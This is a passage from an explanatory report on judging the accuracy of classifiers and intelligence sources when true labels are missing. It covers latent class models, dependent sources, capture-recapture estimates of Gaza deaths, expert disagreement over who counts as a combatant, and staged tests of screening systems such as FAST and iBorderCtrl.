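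Suppose three analysts each sort the same 1,000 files into threats and non-threats. A and B agree on 740 files, A and C on 580, and B and C on 560. C agrees with the others only slightly more often than a coin would, so C is probably the least accurate. For an exact answer, assume that each analyst is right more than half the time, and equally often about threats and non-threats. Double each agreement rate and subtract one, which gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Under independence, each of these numbers is the product of two analysts' accuracies, doubled and reduced by one in the same way. For A, the calculation is:

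√(0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12) = 0.8

A is correct on 90 per cent of the files, since 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. The same calculation gives 80 per cent for B and 60 per cent for C.

A *latent class model* generalises this idea. It assumes that each person belongs to one of two hidden classes and that each source has its own miss rate and false positive rate. The basic form also assumes *conditional independence*, which means that within each class, real threats or non-threats, one source's mistake does not make another's more likely.

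### Two tests in two populations

With only two sources and one population, there are too many unknowns to estimate each source's error rates. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that a second population can supply the missing information. They were addressing a common problem in medicine, where researchers judge a new test against a standard that also makes errors. If researchers treat the standard as perfect, they count its mistakes against the new test. For example, a computer's diagnoses look worse than they are if researchers assume the physician is always right.

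Two tests give four combinations of results. The four shares must add up to one, so each population supplies three free numbers, and two populations supply six. There are also six unknowns: a false positive rate (α) and a miss rate (β) for each test, and the base rate (θ) in each population. The share of people in population *g* who test positive on both tests is:

θ_g(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) + (1 − θ_g)α₁α₂

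The first term counts ill people whom both tests detect, and the second counts healthy people whom both wrongly flag. The other combinations have similar equations.

Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, using results from a school district in the southern United States and a sanatorium in Missouri.

| | School district | Sanatorium |
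|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Mantoux only | 4 | 31 |
| Tine only | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |

An estimated 2.7 per cent of the people in the school district had tuberculosis, as did an estimated 72 per cent of those in the sanatorium. The Mantoux test had a false positive rate of 0.7 per cent and a miss rate of 3.4 per cent. The Tine test's rates were 1.6 and 3.1 per cent.

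The two populations show different kinds of error in the Tine test. Few people in the school district were ill, so nearly all of the nine who tested positive only on the Tine test were probably false positives. Most people in the sanatorium were ill, and by the model's estimates the Tine test missed about 29 of the 31 who tested positive only on the Mantoux.

Hui and Walter could check the model's false negative rates, but not its false positive rates. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the Mantoux test missed 3.0 per cent and the Tine test 3.3 per cent, close to the model's figures. This is reassuring because both are skin tests, so both could have missed an infected person whose skin does not react.

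The method needs three conditions that a security agency would struggle to meet. The two populations must have different base rates, since otherwise infinitely many answers fit equally well. The tests' errors must be independent, which Hui and Walter thought reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Each test must also have the same error rates in both populations, but informants in a town with a violent feud may make many more false accusations than informants elsewhere. Because the method uses six numbers to estimate six unknowns, it leaves no data for testing these assumptions. The only sign that an assumption is wrong is an impossible estimate, such as a negative error rate.

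A second solution always exists, in which the classes swap places. The school district's results fit equally well if 97.3 per cent of its people were ill and both tests nearly always gave the wrong answer. Hui and Walter rule this out by assuming that the standard test is better than chance. That assumption is easy to accept for a medical test but harder to accept for an informant who may be lying.

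### An algorithm for many raters

Three sources are enough for a single population, because they produce eight combinations of votes, or seven free numbers, for seven unknowns. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a method for any number of raters and for labels with more than two values. They designed it for errors in patient records. Companies now use it to combine the answers of people who label data for machine learning, and Toloka, a data-labelling company, documents a version in its software. It works as follows:

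1. Make a first guess at each label, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and calculate the base rate and each rater's error rates.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each file is a threat, giving more weight to raters who make fewer errors.
4. Recalculate the base rate and error rates, counting a file with a 70 per cent probability as 0.7 of a threat and 0.3 of a non-threat.
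5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose that half of the three analysts' 1,000 files are threats. Measured against the majority vote, A appears to be right 88 per cent of the time, B 86 per cent and C 70 per cent. At these rates, the probability that A flags a file and the other two clear it is 0.88 × 0.14 × 0.30 = 0.037 for a threat and 0.12 × 0.86 × 0.70 = 0.072 for a non-threat. A file with this pattern therefore has a 34 per cent chance of being a threat.

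After another round, the estimated accuracies are 86, 84 and 63 per cent. They eventually settle at 90, 80 and 60, the same answer as before.

| Analysts who flag the file | Files | Chance of a threat, first round | Chance of a threat, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 220 | 99% | 98% |
| A and B | 150 | 95% | 96% |
| A and C | 70 | 74% | 77% |
| A only | 60 | 34% | 60% |
| B and C | 60 | 66% | 40% |
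| B only | 70 | 26% | 23% |
| C only | 150 | 5% | 4% |
| None | 220 | 1% | 2% |

By the end, A's vote outweighs B's and C's combined. This is the method's advantage over a majority vote, which would get most of these 120 disputed files wrong. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", but it converges on the best fit to the votes, which may not be the truth.

### Three sources and one intercept

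Suppose an informant's report, an analyst's note and a model's score all rest on the same phone intercept. The informant heard about the call from the officers who recruited him, the analyst read the transcript, and the model uses the call as an input. If the call was innocent, all three are likely to be wrong.

Imagine 10,000 men, of whom 2,000 are fighters. An intercept looks suspicious for 1,600 of the fighters and for 2,400 of the other 8,000 men. Each source flags 90 per cent of the men with a suspicious intercept and 10 per cent of the rest, and the sources depart from the intercept independently of one another. A latent class model would then give these results for each source:

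| | Model's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 20% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 26% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 34% |
| Precision | 86% | 35% |
| Chance that a man flagged by all three is a fighter | 99.8% | 40% |

The model has correctly divided the men into those with a suspicious intercept and those without one, but nothing in the calculation refers to fighting. Latent classes are whatever division best explains why the sources agree, and the analyst names them afterwards.

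More sources of the same kind would not help. A fourth reader of the intercepts would agree with the other three, as the model predicts, and the agency would become more confident in the wrong answer. Even a better source may not help. Suppose the agency captures a payroll that lists 90 per cent of the fighters and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the other men. The model would still form its classes around the three sources that agree. Because the payroll disagrees with them, the model would rate it the least accurate source when it is the most accurate, and would put its miss rate at 61 per cent when it is really 10.

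This can happen even when the sources don't share a document. A neighbour, a drone analyst and a model that uses phone data may all flag a man as suspicious because he travels at night. The hidden class could then be people who travel at night, or more generally people who all the sources would flag as suspicious, and it would include smugglers, shift workers and the journalist whom SKYNET ranked first.

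Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) measured the effect of a milder form of dependence in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*. They simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to succeed or fail together on people with the disease. They then fitted a model that assumed independence to 1,000 datasets for each of 504 combinations of settings. The model typically overstated the share of ill people that the two related tests caught by about 9 percentage points, and in the worst cases by 40 or more.

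The usual checks often failed to find the cause. They look for pairs of tests that agree more or less often than the fitted model predicts. In the simulations, one common check picked out the related pair only 12 per cent of the time and wrongly flagged the two unrelated tests 65 per cent of the time. As with the payroll, the likely explanation is that the model bases its estimate of who has the disease on the related tests, so the misfit shows up in the others. Checks of overall fit did better but still missed the problem in a quarter to a third of cases.

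### What can still be estimated when sources are related

A model can allow for dependence by adding terms for pairs of sources that tend to err together. Each term is another unknown, and the number of possible vote combinations limits how many unknowns the data can determine.

| Sources | Free numbers in the data | Unknowns if all are independent | Unknowns if every pair may be related in both classes |
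|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 31 |
| 6 | 63 | 13 | 43 |

With four sources, a statistician can usually add a few terms for relationships between sources, but cannot allow every pair to be related. Estimating the unknowns requires enough data, but that is not always sufficient, for example when two populations have equal base rates.

Knowing in advance which sources are related therefore helps a great deal. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, simulated data modelled on real studies of HIV, tuberculosis and other diseases. Models that included the correct pairs of related tests were much less biased than models that assumed independence, though their performance varied. The researchers also tried including a term for every pair and using statistical penalties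 to shrink the unneeded terms towards zero. This worked reasonably well when the tests were related only among ill people, but the calculation often failed to settle on an answer when the patterns were more complicated.

Doctors can often tell which tests are related from how the tests work. Two HIV tests that detect closely related antibodies are likely to err together. To judge whether its reports are related, an intelligence agency would need a record of where each one came from. If three reports all rest on one intercept, the agency should count them as one source, and it can't estimate a source's error rate from that source alone. If nobody kept the record, or an informant concealed where he heard a story, the statistician has to guess which reports are related.

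Outside evidence can fill part of the gap. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* supplies its model with priors, which are probability distributions based on existing evidence about the standard test's error rates. Medical researchers can take their priors from studies of patients with confirmed diagnoses, but an agency that had similar studies of confirmed fighters would have less need of the method. The article also finds that ignoring dependence between the tests exaggerates how much a new test adds to an old one. A supplier's claim that its software improves on analysts' judgments could be inflated in the same way if both use the same phone data.

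In the example of the 10,000 men, no amount of further data from the three sources would reveal the mistake, because the votes fit two accounts equally well. The classes could be real fighters and others, with sources that share many errors, or they could be something else, with sources that are independent. Evidence other than the votes is needed to tell which account is right.

### Judging classifiers from agreement alone

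Recent work on AI safety has returned to this problem because developers increasingly use AI systems to grade other AI systems and then need a way to evaluate those graders. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2024) treats the problem as algebra on the results of one finite test, with no assumptions about probability distributions. The inputs are the number of times each of the eight possible voting patterns occurs when three classifiers answer questions with two possible answers.

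The main theorem is that if the three classifiers' errors are exactly uncorrelated on that test, only two sets of scores fit the counts, and one of them is correct. The two are mirror images, as in Hui and Walter's method. Corrada-Emmanuel chooses the one with the higher total accuracy.

In one experiment, three neural networks sorted 20,000 American census records by whether the person had a job. The true share without a job was 10 per cent. The algebra gave an estimate of 8.9 per cent, while treating the majority vote as correct gave 17.9 per cent. Corrada-Emmanuel had made the networks' errors nearly independent by training them on different records and different facts about each person. Armies and police forces tend instead to give every analyst and model whatever data they have.

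Another theorem can help detect some correlated errors. The true share of threats in a finite test is a ratio of two whole numbers, and the method calculates it by solving a quadratic equation. If the solution contains a square root that does not simplify to such a ratio, the errors must have been correlated. Correlated errors can also produce a whole-number ratio, so getting one does not show that the errors were independent.

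This warning is of limited use. It appeared in all of Corrada-Emmanuel's experiments, although the correlations were only about a tenth of their possible size and the estimates were fairly good. But it would not appear for the three sources that rest on one intercept. For the 10,000 men, the formula gives a base rate of exactly 40 or 60 per cent, with no unresolved square root, although the true rate is 20 per cent.

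In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) drops the assumption of independence and asks only which scores are possible. Two experts who disagree about anything cannot both be perfect. If they agree about everything, no score can be ruled out, since both may be right every time or wrong every time.

The number of people each source flags can be enough to set firm limits on the sources' accuracy. Suppose one analyst flags 20 of 100 men and another flags 60 of the same 100. They cannot both be right about at least 70 per cent of the threats and 70 per cent of the non-threats. If there are *Q* threats, the first analyst must flag at least 0.7*Q* of them, so 0.7*Q* is at most 20. The second must clear at least 0.7(100 − *Q*) men, so that is at most 40. Adding these together would require 70 to be at most 60, which is impossible whatever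 *Q* is. The highest standard that both could meet is 60 per cent.

Corrada-Emmanuel applies this reasoning to 25 comparisons of chatbot answers, which a panel of researchers and the AI model GPT-4 both graded. Each grader could prefer either answer or call a tie. Whatever the correct grades are, at least one grader was right no more than 46 per cent of the time on at least one of the three labels. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses the same example to build an alarm that sounds when graders cannot all be meeting a chosen standard, such as 50 per cent accuracy.

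An agency could run such an alarm on its analysts today, and if it sounded, at least one of them would certainly be below standard. The agency would not know which one, and if the alarm stayed quiet, it still would not know whether any of them was above standard. The three sources that share an intercept each flag 42 per cent of the men, so an alarm that compares their totals would never sound. Comparing their answers for each man helps a little. Any two of the sources disagree about 18 per cent of the men, so at least one of the two must be wrong about at least 9 per cent, though each is actually wrong about 32 per cent.

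The logic also assumes that every question has a correct answer, and Corrada-Emmanuel points out that consistency cannot establish this. For example, there may be no correct answer about the supply driver's legal status.

### Counting deaths that nobody recorded

The overlap between sources can also show how many people are missing from all of them. Suppose one list of the dead has 60 names, another has 50, and 30 names appear on both. The first list contains 30 of the second list's 50 names, or 60 per cent. If it also contains 60 per cent of everyone who died, then 60 names are 60 per cent of the total, and 100 people died:

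60 × 50 / 30 = 100

The two lists together name 80 people, so 20 deaths went unrecorded. Statisticians call this method *capture-recapture*, because biologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking some animals, releasing them and counting how many marked animals appear in a second catch.

Dependence matters here too. Suppose that people on the second list were twice as likely as other victims to be on the first, perhaps because both lists cover the city better than the countryside. The first list then contains 60 per cent of the people on the second and only 30 per cent of everyone else. Its 30 remaining names are 30 per cent of 100 people, so the true total is 150, not the estimated 100. If families instead use an online form mainly for deaths that hospitals missed, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high. The estimate will also be too high if clerks fail to match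 different spellings of a name. With 25 matches instead of 30, it rises from 100 to 120.

A third list allows statisticians to estimate some of the dependence between pairs of lists. Each recorded death then falls into one of seven combinations, from "on the first list only" to "on all three", and statisticians want to estimate how many deaths fall into the eighth, "on none". They still have to assume that the pattern among recorded deaths extends to the unrecorded ones.

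*Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2025) used three lists to estimate deaths from injury between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024. Gaza's health ministry ran two of them, a hospital list and an online survey, and the third came from obituaries on social media. The researchers filled in missing details statistically and fitted several models, each with different assumptions about which lists were related. The models also allowed for some kinds of people being more likely than others to appear on a list. Averaging the models gave 64,260 deaths, with a 95 per cent interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry's own count was about 38,000, which is 41 per cent lower.

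In *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) object that two of the three lists came from the ministry, which makes the study less independent of the official figures. They also note that the intervals from different plausible models ranged from 47,457 to 88,332. The estimate varied with the form of dependence assumed between the lists, and the data could not show which form was right.

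Their own study is a useful check because it does not rely on overlapping lists. Interviewers visited 2,000 households around the start of January 2025 and asked what had happened to each person who had lived there before the war. The resulting estimate was 75,200 violent deaths by 5 January 2025, with an interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's figure for the same period was about 35 per cent lower, a shortfall similar to the one Jamaluddine and colleagues found.

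Two methods that could fail for different reasons are better evidence than two readings of one intercept, but they may still miss the same deaths. The survey could not include households in which everyone had died, and such families would also have fewer relatives to report a death or post an obituary. The interviewers could not enter the north of Gaza or Rafah, although they sampled people displaced from there. Spagat and colleagues estimate that higher death rates in those areas could raise their total by 7 to 27 per cent. Leaving out the interview team that recorded the most deaths lowers the total to 64,100.

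Neither study establishes how many of the dead were fighters. Spagat and colleagues estimate that women, children and people over 64 made up 56 per cent of violent deaths. If every fighter was a man aged 18 to 64, fighters made up at most about 44 per cent of those deaths, but the researchers did not ask who fought.

Researchers could in principle use capture-recapture to estimate the number of dead fighters by comparing an army's list with the armed group's own death notices. Suppose the army names 8,000 dead fighters, the group announces 5,000, and 4,000 names appear on both lists. The formula gives an estimate of 10,000 dead fighters. But if 2,000 of the army's names belong to civilians, who never appear in the group's notices, the calculation should use only the other 6,000, and the estimate falls to 7,500. The method estimates how many fighters are missing from both lists, on the assumption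 that everyone listed was a fighter.

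## How should a classifier be scored when qualified judges disagree?

Latent class models assume that each person has one true label, which the sources report with errors. But qualified judges may read the same file, make no obvious mistake and still label the person differently. A tester then has to decide whose label to score the classifier against.

### How much do experts disagree?

Legal and military experts disagree widely about how to apply a related rule, *proportionality*, which forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested how reliably people apply this rule. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the study surveyed 289 academic experts in the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli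 officers, and 960 American citizens. Participants read two military scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

Unlike the lay participants, the experts and officers understood the principle and responded to the relevant facts. Yet neither the experts nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing with one another. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said the team had hoped experts would help establish how many civilian deaths a given military gain could justify, "but they couldn't". A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance.

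Experts may agree more often when choosing between two categories than when judging an amount, as proportionality requires. Legal or military experts appear never to have classified the same people as combatants or civilians in a published experiment, so the rate of disagreement is unknown. People who have lived through war also differ. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *From Bosnia to Somalia* reports that those interviewed by CIVIC, an organisation concerned with civilians in conflict, had varied ideas of who is a combatant and found it hard to distinguish combatants from civilians.

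The closest experiment, reported in *What I don't know can hurt you* (Danielson, Conway and Vonasch, 2024), asked 464 members of the American public whether a pilot should bomb a farmhouse containing an Islamic State fighter who made chemical weapons and one other person. Seventy-eight per cent said yes when told that the other person was an Islamic State soldier, 24 per cent when told it was an innocent farmer, and 58.5 per cent when told that nothing was known about the person. If approval rises linearly with the chance that the other person is an enemy, participants who were told nothing was known answered as though that chance were about 64 per cent.

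The question was whether to bomb, not who the bystander was, so the answers are indirect evidence of how people would label bystanders. Still, they run against the presumption that a person is a civilian when there is doubt. An agency that hired annotators without legal training might end up with labels that count doubtful cases as fighters, even if its instructions didn't call for this.

### Why judges disagree

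Suppose five lawyers read the file of a man who drives supplies for an armed group one day a week. Three call him a combatant and two call him a civilian. They may be guessing differently about a missing fact, such as whether he delivers ammunition during attacks. They may agree on the facts but apply different rules, such as the Red Cross and Pentagon readings of the law that *Totality of the Circumstances* contrasts. Or they may have different values, with one lawyer more worried about sparing a fighter and another more worried about killing a civilian.

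A tester can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If the lawyers agree once they learn what the man delivers, they disagreed because they lacked that information. If they agree once the tester tells them to use the same definition, the cause was an unclear rule. To detect differing values, the tester can ask each lawyer how likely the man is to meet the definition and, separately, how sure an attacker should be. If the lawyers give similar answers to the first question but different answers to the second, that suggests their values differ. Some lawyers may have been careless, and the tester can check for this by giving them the same file again a few weeks later.

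In the proportionality experiment, everyone assigned the same scenario read the same description, so unequal information probably doesn't explain their disagreement. "Excessive" has no numerical threshold, and according to the Israel Democracy Institute's article, political beliefs, culture and experience influence people's answers. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, a study of 331 lawyers and legal academics, found that their judgments about targeted killings responded to legally relevant facts. Experts can therefore agree about which facts matter and still reach different verdicts.

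### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Suppose five judges label 100 files. They are unanimous on 60 and split three to two on the other 40. A classifier that always sides with the majority will match a randomly chosen judge on all 60 unanimous files and on three-fifths of the rest:

0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.84

No classifier can exceed 84 per cent agreement with the judges, because any answer on a disputed file contradicts at least two of the five. A developer who reports 84 per cent may therefore have reached the maximum, and one who reports 95 per cent must have used different files or a different measure.

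Two judges picked at random from the panel agree on 76 per cent of the files, because when the panel splits three to two, only four of the ten possible pairs agree. The classifier therefore agrees with the judges more often than they agree with each other. It could do this by learning to predict the majority, so the result doesn't mean that it applies the law better than they do.

Testers often avoid the ceiling by treating the majority vote as the correct label. The same classifier then scores 100 per cent, and readers cannot tell that the judges disagreed. If the wider legal profession is split 60 to 40 on each disputed file, a new panel of five would reach the opposite majority on about 32 per cent of those files, and the classifier would score about 87 per cent against the new panel's labels.

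Majority labels also give a mistake on a clear file the same weight as a mistake on a disputed one. Compare two classifiers on the same 100 files:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous files labelled correctly, of 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Disputed files where it matches the majority, of 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Agreement with the majority label | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement with a randomly chosen judge | 80% | 64% |

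Classifiers A and B score equally well against the judges' majority verdict, but B contradicts all five judges on 20 files and A never does. A buyer who saw only the majority score would miss this difference.

### One set of flags under five labelling rules

Suppose the judges unanimously call 30 of the 100 people combatants and 30 civilians. They disagree about the other 40, and a majority calls 20 of them combatants and 20 civilians. A classifier flags exactly the 50 people whom a majority calls combatants.

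| How the tester labels the disputed people | Precision | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| By majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| Combatant if any judge says so | 100% | 29% |
| Civilian if any judge says so | 60% | 0% |
| Each vote counts as one-fifth of a label | 84% | 16% |
| Leaves them out | 100% | 0% |

In *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, Steging and Zbiegień (2025) compared similar rules for making training labels. They trained software to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation of the right to a fair trial. A Chamber of seven judges decides most cases, and a 17-judge Grand Chamber makes the final ruling in a few. They treated the Grand Chamber's rulings as the ground truth, but only 191 cases had one. For the other 5,902, nobody knows what the Grand Chamber would have decided. They call this *label indeterminacy*, meaning that a label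 can't be known because someone's decision affected the outcome. In these cases, it was the decision not to refer the case to the Grand Chamber.

The researchers tried nine ways of handling these cases, five of which used the Chamber judges' individual votes. In one case, the predicted probability of a violation was 0.93 when a single vote for a violation was enough to label a training case as a violation, and 0.02 when the only Chamber cases in the training data were those with unanimous votes. The researchers found nothing in the case itself that clearly explained the difference.

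The choice of court also affected the score. Software trained in the usual way, which treats Chamber decisions as final, scored 14 on later Chamber cases and −5 on later Grand Chamber cases, where 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. There were only 34 Grand Chamber cases, so scores on them are too uncertain to rank the nine methods. Each method also depends on an assumption that nobody can verify, for example that unanimous judges are right.

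In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) found a similar sensitivity in data with missing outcomes rather than split votes. They used 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases, including many defendants held in jail, whose behaviour if released is unknown. They handled these defendants' labels in five ways and trained three types of model. The labelling method changed the predictions more than the type of model did.

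They suggest a sensitivity test that assumes first that all the detained defendants would have appeared, then that none would have, and uses the results as lower and upper bounds. A tester with a divided panel can do much the same by scoring the classifier twice, first counting a person as a combatant if any judge says so, then as a civilian if any judge says so, and publishing both results. In the example, the tester would report precision as 60 to 100 per cent.

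### Matching the score to the disagreement

A tester can also keep the split among the judges as the label. If three of five judges call a man a combatant, the best answer for a classifier that gives probabilities is 60 per cent. One common score averages the squared differences between the classifier's probability and each judge's vote, counted as 1 or 0, so a lower score is better. An answer of 60 per cent scores 0.24 and an answer of 100 per cent scores 0.40. Against the majority label alone, the 60 per cent answer scores 0.16 and the 100 per cent answer scores 0. Scoring against majority labels therefore favours a classifier that is certain even when the judges disagreed.

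This approach suits disagreement about missing facts, where the spread of opinion reflects real uncertainty. But the 60 per cent is the share of judges, not the probability that the man is a combatant, and an officer could easily confuse the two. A panel of five also gives only a rough estimate of how lawyers in general would split. If they would split 60 to 40, only about a third of such panels will split three to two the same way. These sampling errors tend to average out over many files, but they matter for any one person.

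Averaging makes less sense when the rule is unclear. Suppose the three judges who say "combatant" all follow the Pentagon's reading and the two who say "civilian" all follow the Red Cross's. Averaging their votes would rate the man 60 per cent combatant, which neither reading supports. The judges agree within each reading, so a classifier could score up to 100 per cent under either. The tester should have every judge label every file under both definitions and publish a score for each, as with the earlier list of 100 people, where precision ranged from 40 to 90 per cent. But an agency may then quote only the best score.

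Reporting clear and disputed files separately works whatever the cause of the disagreement, and it would distinguish classifier A from classifier B. However, the number of files that count as clear depends on the size of the panel. If each judge has an independent 5 per cent chance of dissenting on an easy file, five judges will be unanimous on 77 per cent of such files and twenty judges on only 36 per cent. A tester therefore needs to publish the panel's size and the number of files in each group.

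Judges can also be given a third answer, "undetermined". Without it, they have to pick a label even when they find both defensible, so a three-to-two split may come from five judges who were all undecided. Judges who choose "undetermined" should state whether they lack a fact or find the law unclear, because further investigation can help only when a fact is missing.

If a classifier can abstain, its precision means little without the share of files it labeled, because a system that labels only the ten easiest files may get them all right. The tester also needs to know what the agency does with the files marked "undetermined". Abstaining may spare a fighter if analysts treat that label as a reason to leave someone alone, but it may still lead to an attack on a civilian if they treat it as a weaker flag.

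### Using experts' consistent decisions as labels

Most agencies have only one expert's decision on each case, so they cannot measure agreement directly. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, proposed finding the types of case on which experts nearly always decide the same way, and using those decisions as labels. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, developed the idea as follows:

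1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions from the case records.
2. Select the cases where the model is at least 95 per cent sure of the decision.
3. Estimate how each prediction would change if one expert's past decisions had slightly more weight, and drop cases where the prediction depends on only a few experts.
4. Use the experts' decision as the label for the remaining selected cases, and the observed outcome for all others.
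5. Train the final model on this mixture of labels.

When experts never investigate a type of case, selective labels leave a gap that reweighting cannot fill. The experts' consistent refusal to investigate those cases may contain information that can fill it.

The researchers tested the method on 46,544 calls to a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The county's software predicts whether a child will be removed from home, but workers look for any serious risk, including risks that help other than removal could reduce. The researchers therefore also checked whether the investigator substantiated the report and whether the family was offered services. None of the models was trained on either outcome.

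Among the quarter of investigated calls that each model ranked highest, the model trained only on removals did worst on substantiated reports and services. The model trained only on workers' decisions did better on both but much worse on removals. Training on mixed labels considerably improved precision for substantiated reports and services while keeping most of the accuracy for removals. These results cover only calls that workers chose to investigate. The simpler 2018 version did not change overall performance on the county's data, probably because it added labels only for the few calls that workers almost always declined.

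The method assumes that experts who agree are right. To see what happens when they are wrong, De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated 20 experts, some of them biased against women, choosing which emergency patients to prioritise. On the index used below, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Simulated bias | Outcomes only | Mixed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the experts reject every woman | 0.795 | 0.816 |
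| All experts reject 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| One expert sees 95% of the women and rejects them all | 0.795 | 0.801 |
| All experts reject every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method handles the first three biases because under them the experts' decisions either vary or depend too heavily on one person. When every expert makes the same mistake, the method treats it as knowledge. One warning sign of this is a large change in how often the model selects each group after the experts' labels are added. The gap between women's and men's selection rates shifted by 59 percentage points in the last simulation, compared with 10 to 21 points in the others. A large shift doesn't prove bias, because the groups may really differ.

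Military labels could easily resemble the last row. Operation Haymaker labeled unidentified dead men "enemy killed in action" by default. A model could predict that label almost perfectly, whichever reviewer wrote it, and the method would treat it as expert knowledge. But the reviewers would agree because they had all followed the same instruction. The researchers in Allegheny County could check the experts against other outcomes, but a military may have no other outcomes for the men it has killed.

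### Should experts vote on who is a combatant?

A person's status depends on what he did and what the law says, so a vote among judges can't change it. The legal duty to distinguish civilians from combatants also falls on the parties to the conflict, as Melzer explains, not on a panel of academics. An agency could also choose judges who share its views. A panel from its own legal office might agree about nearly everyone, and the agency could then present that agreement as accuracy.

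These are good reasons not to treat the vote as the truth, but they are not reasons to withhold it. A split among informed judges indicates doubt, and the civilian presumption applies in cases of doubt. In the example of 100 files, applying the presumption wherever two of the five judges say "civilian" would protect 20 of the 50 people the classifier flags. Some of those 20 may be fighters, but the presumption applies despite that risk.

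This reply is strongest when judges disagree because a fact is missing. If they disagree about the law, a commander may have no doubt under the government's own reading, and it is less clear that other lawyers' opinions trigger the presumption. A lone dissent is also weak evidence of doubt if the dissenting judge misread the file. An agency would have to decide in advance how much disagreement counts, and publish who the judges were and which definition each used.

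## Can staged tests and random checks supply the missing labels?

A panel of judges can label people only from what is in their files, so if a file does not show what a person did or intended, an agency has to find out some other way or use cases where it already knows the answer. In a *staged test*, some volunteers pretend to be threats and others behave normally, so the tester knows the right label for each. In a *random check*, the agency picks real people by chance, regardless of their scores, and investigates all of them. Agencies have tried both methods at airports and borders.

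### Volunteers who pretend to be threats

The US Department of Homeland Security paid for research on detecting hostile intent, including Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST). FAST used thermal cameras, heart monitors and other sensors to look for signs of "malintent" in people walking past. In These Times' *Uncle Sam’s ‘Mal-intent’* describes a test in Maryland in which 140 paid volunteers walked through two trailers fitted with the sensors. The testers told some of them to try to smuggle a disruptive device through. A department spokesman said the system was 78 per cent accurate at detecting malintent and 80 per cent at detecting deception.

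The 78 per cent score is hard to interpret without knowing how many volunteers were smugglers. If 31 of the 140 were, a machine that flagged nobody would also have scored 78 per cent.

In an earlier programme summary, the Department of Homeland Security reported more than 800 participants and "up to" 81 per cent accuracy in the laboratory. That result came from contact sensors, which would be impractical in a moving queue. Weinberger reports in *Terrorist 'Pre-crime' Detector Field Tested in U.S* that the department later tried FAST outside the laboratory, at an undisclosed site in the north-eastern United States. Trying the sensors on the public can show whether they work in a real building, but it provides no labels, because nobody knows what the passers-by intend.

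The European Union funded a similar project, iBorderCtrl. *AI Lie Detector?* (Meyer, 2018) describes a €4.5 million pilot in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers would upload their passport, visa and proof of funds before the trip, then answer questions from a computer-generated border guard while software looked for tiny facial movements linked to lying. In the laboratory test, volunteers told the truth or lied about a packed suitcase.

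The Intercept (2019) reports that the researchers tested the system on 32 people and put its accuracy at 75 per cent. If it was right about 24 of the 32, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 57 to 89 per cent. The group included fewer Asian or Arabic people than white Europeans, and fewer women than men. If eight volunteers belonged to a minority and the system was right about six of them, the interval for that minority would run from 35 to 97 per cent.

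If one traveller in 1,000 lied, the software would flag about 333 honest travellers for every liar it caught, even if the 75 per cent accuracy figure were exact and applied equally to liars and honest people.

### Why acted intent may differ from real intent

A staged test could make a classifier look better or worse than it is, because volunteers are in a different situation from the people they represent. A volunteer with a fake device risks nothing worse than a longer interview. Someone carrying a real bomb may be far more frightened, which would make them easier to detect, or may have rehearsed or feel calm about dying, which would make them harder to detect. Honest volunteers also differ from honest travellers, who may be about to miss a flight or have a reason to fear the border police.

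*Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed research on lie detection. It found that people who judge by behaviour are right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The Department of Homeland Security replied that most of this research used low-stakes lies in laboratories and did not apply to airports. GAO answered that some of the studies concerned serious situations, such as police interviews with an accused murderer. If the department is right about low-stakes lies, its objection also applies to its own tests of FAST, which used paid volunteers.

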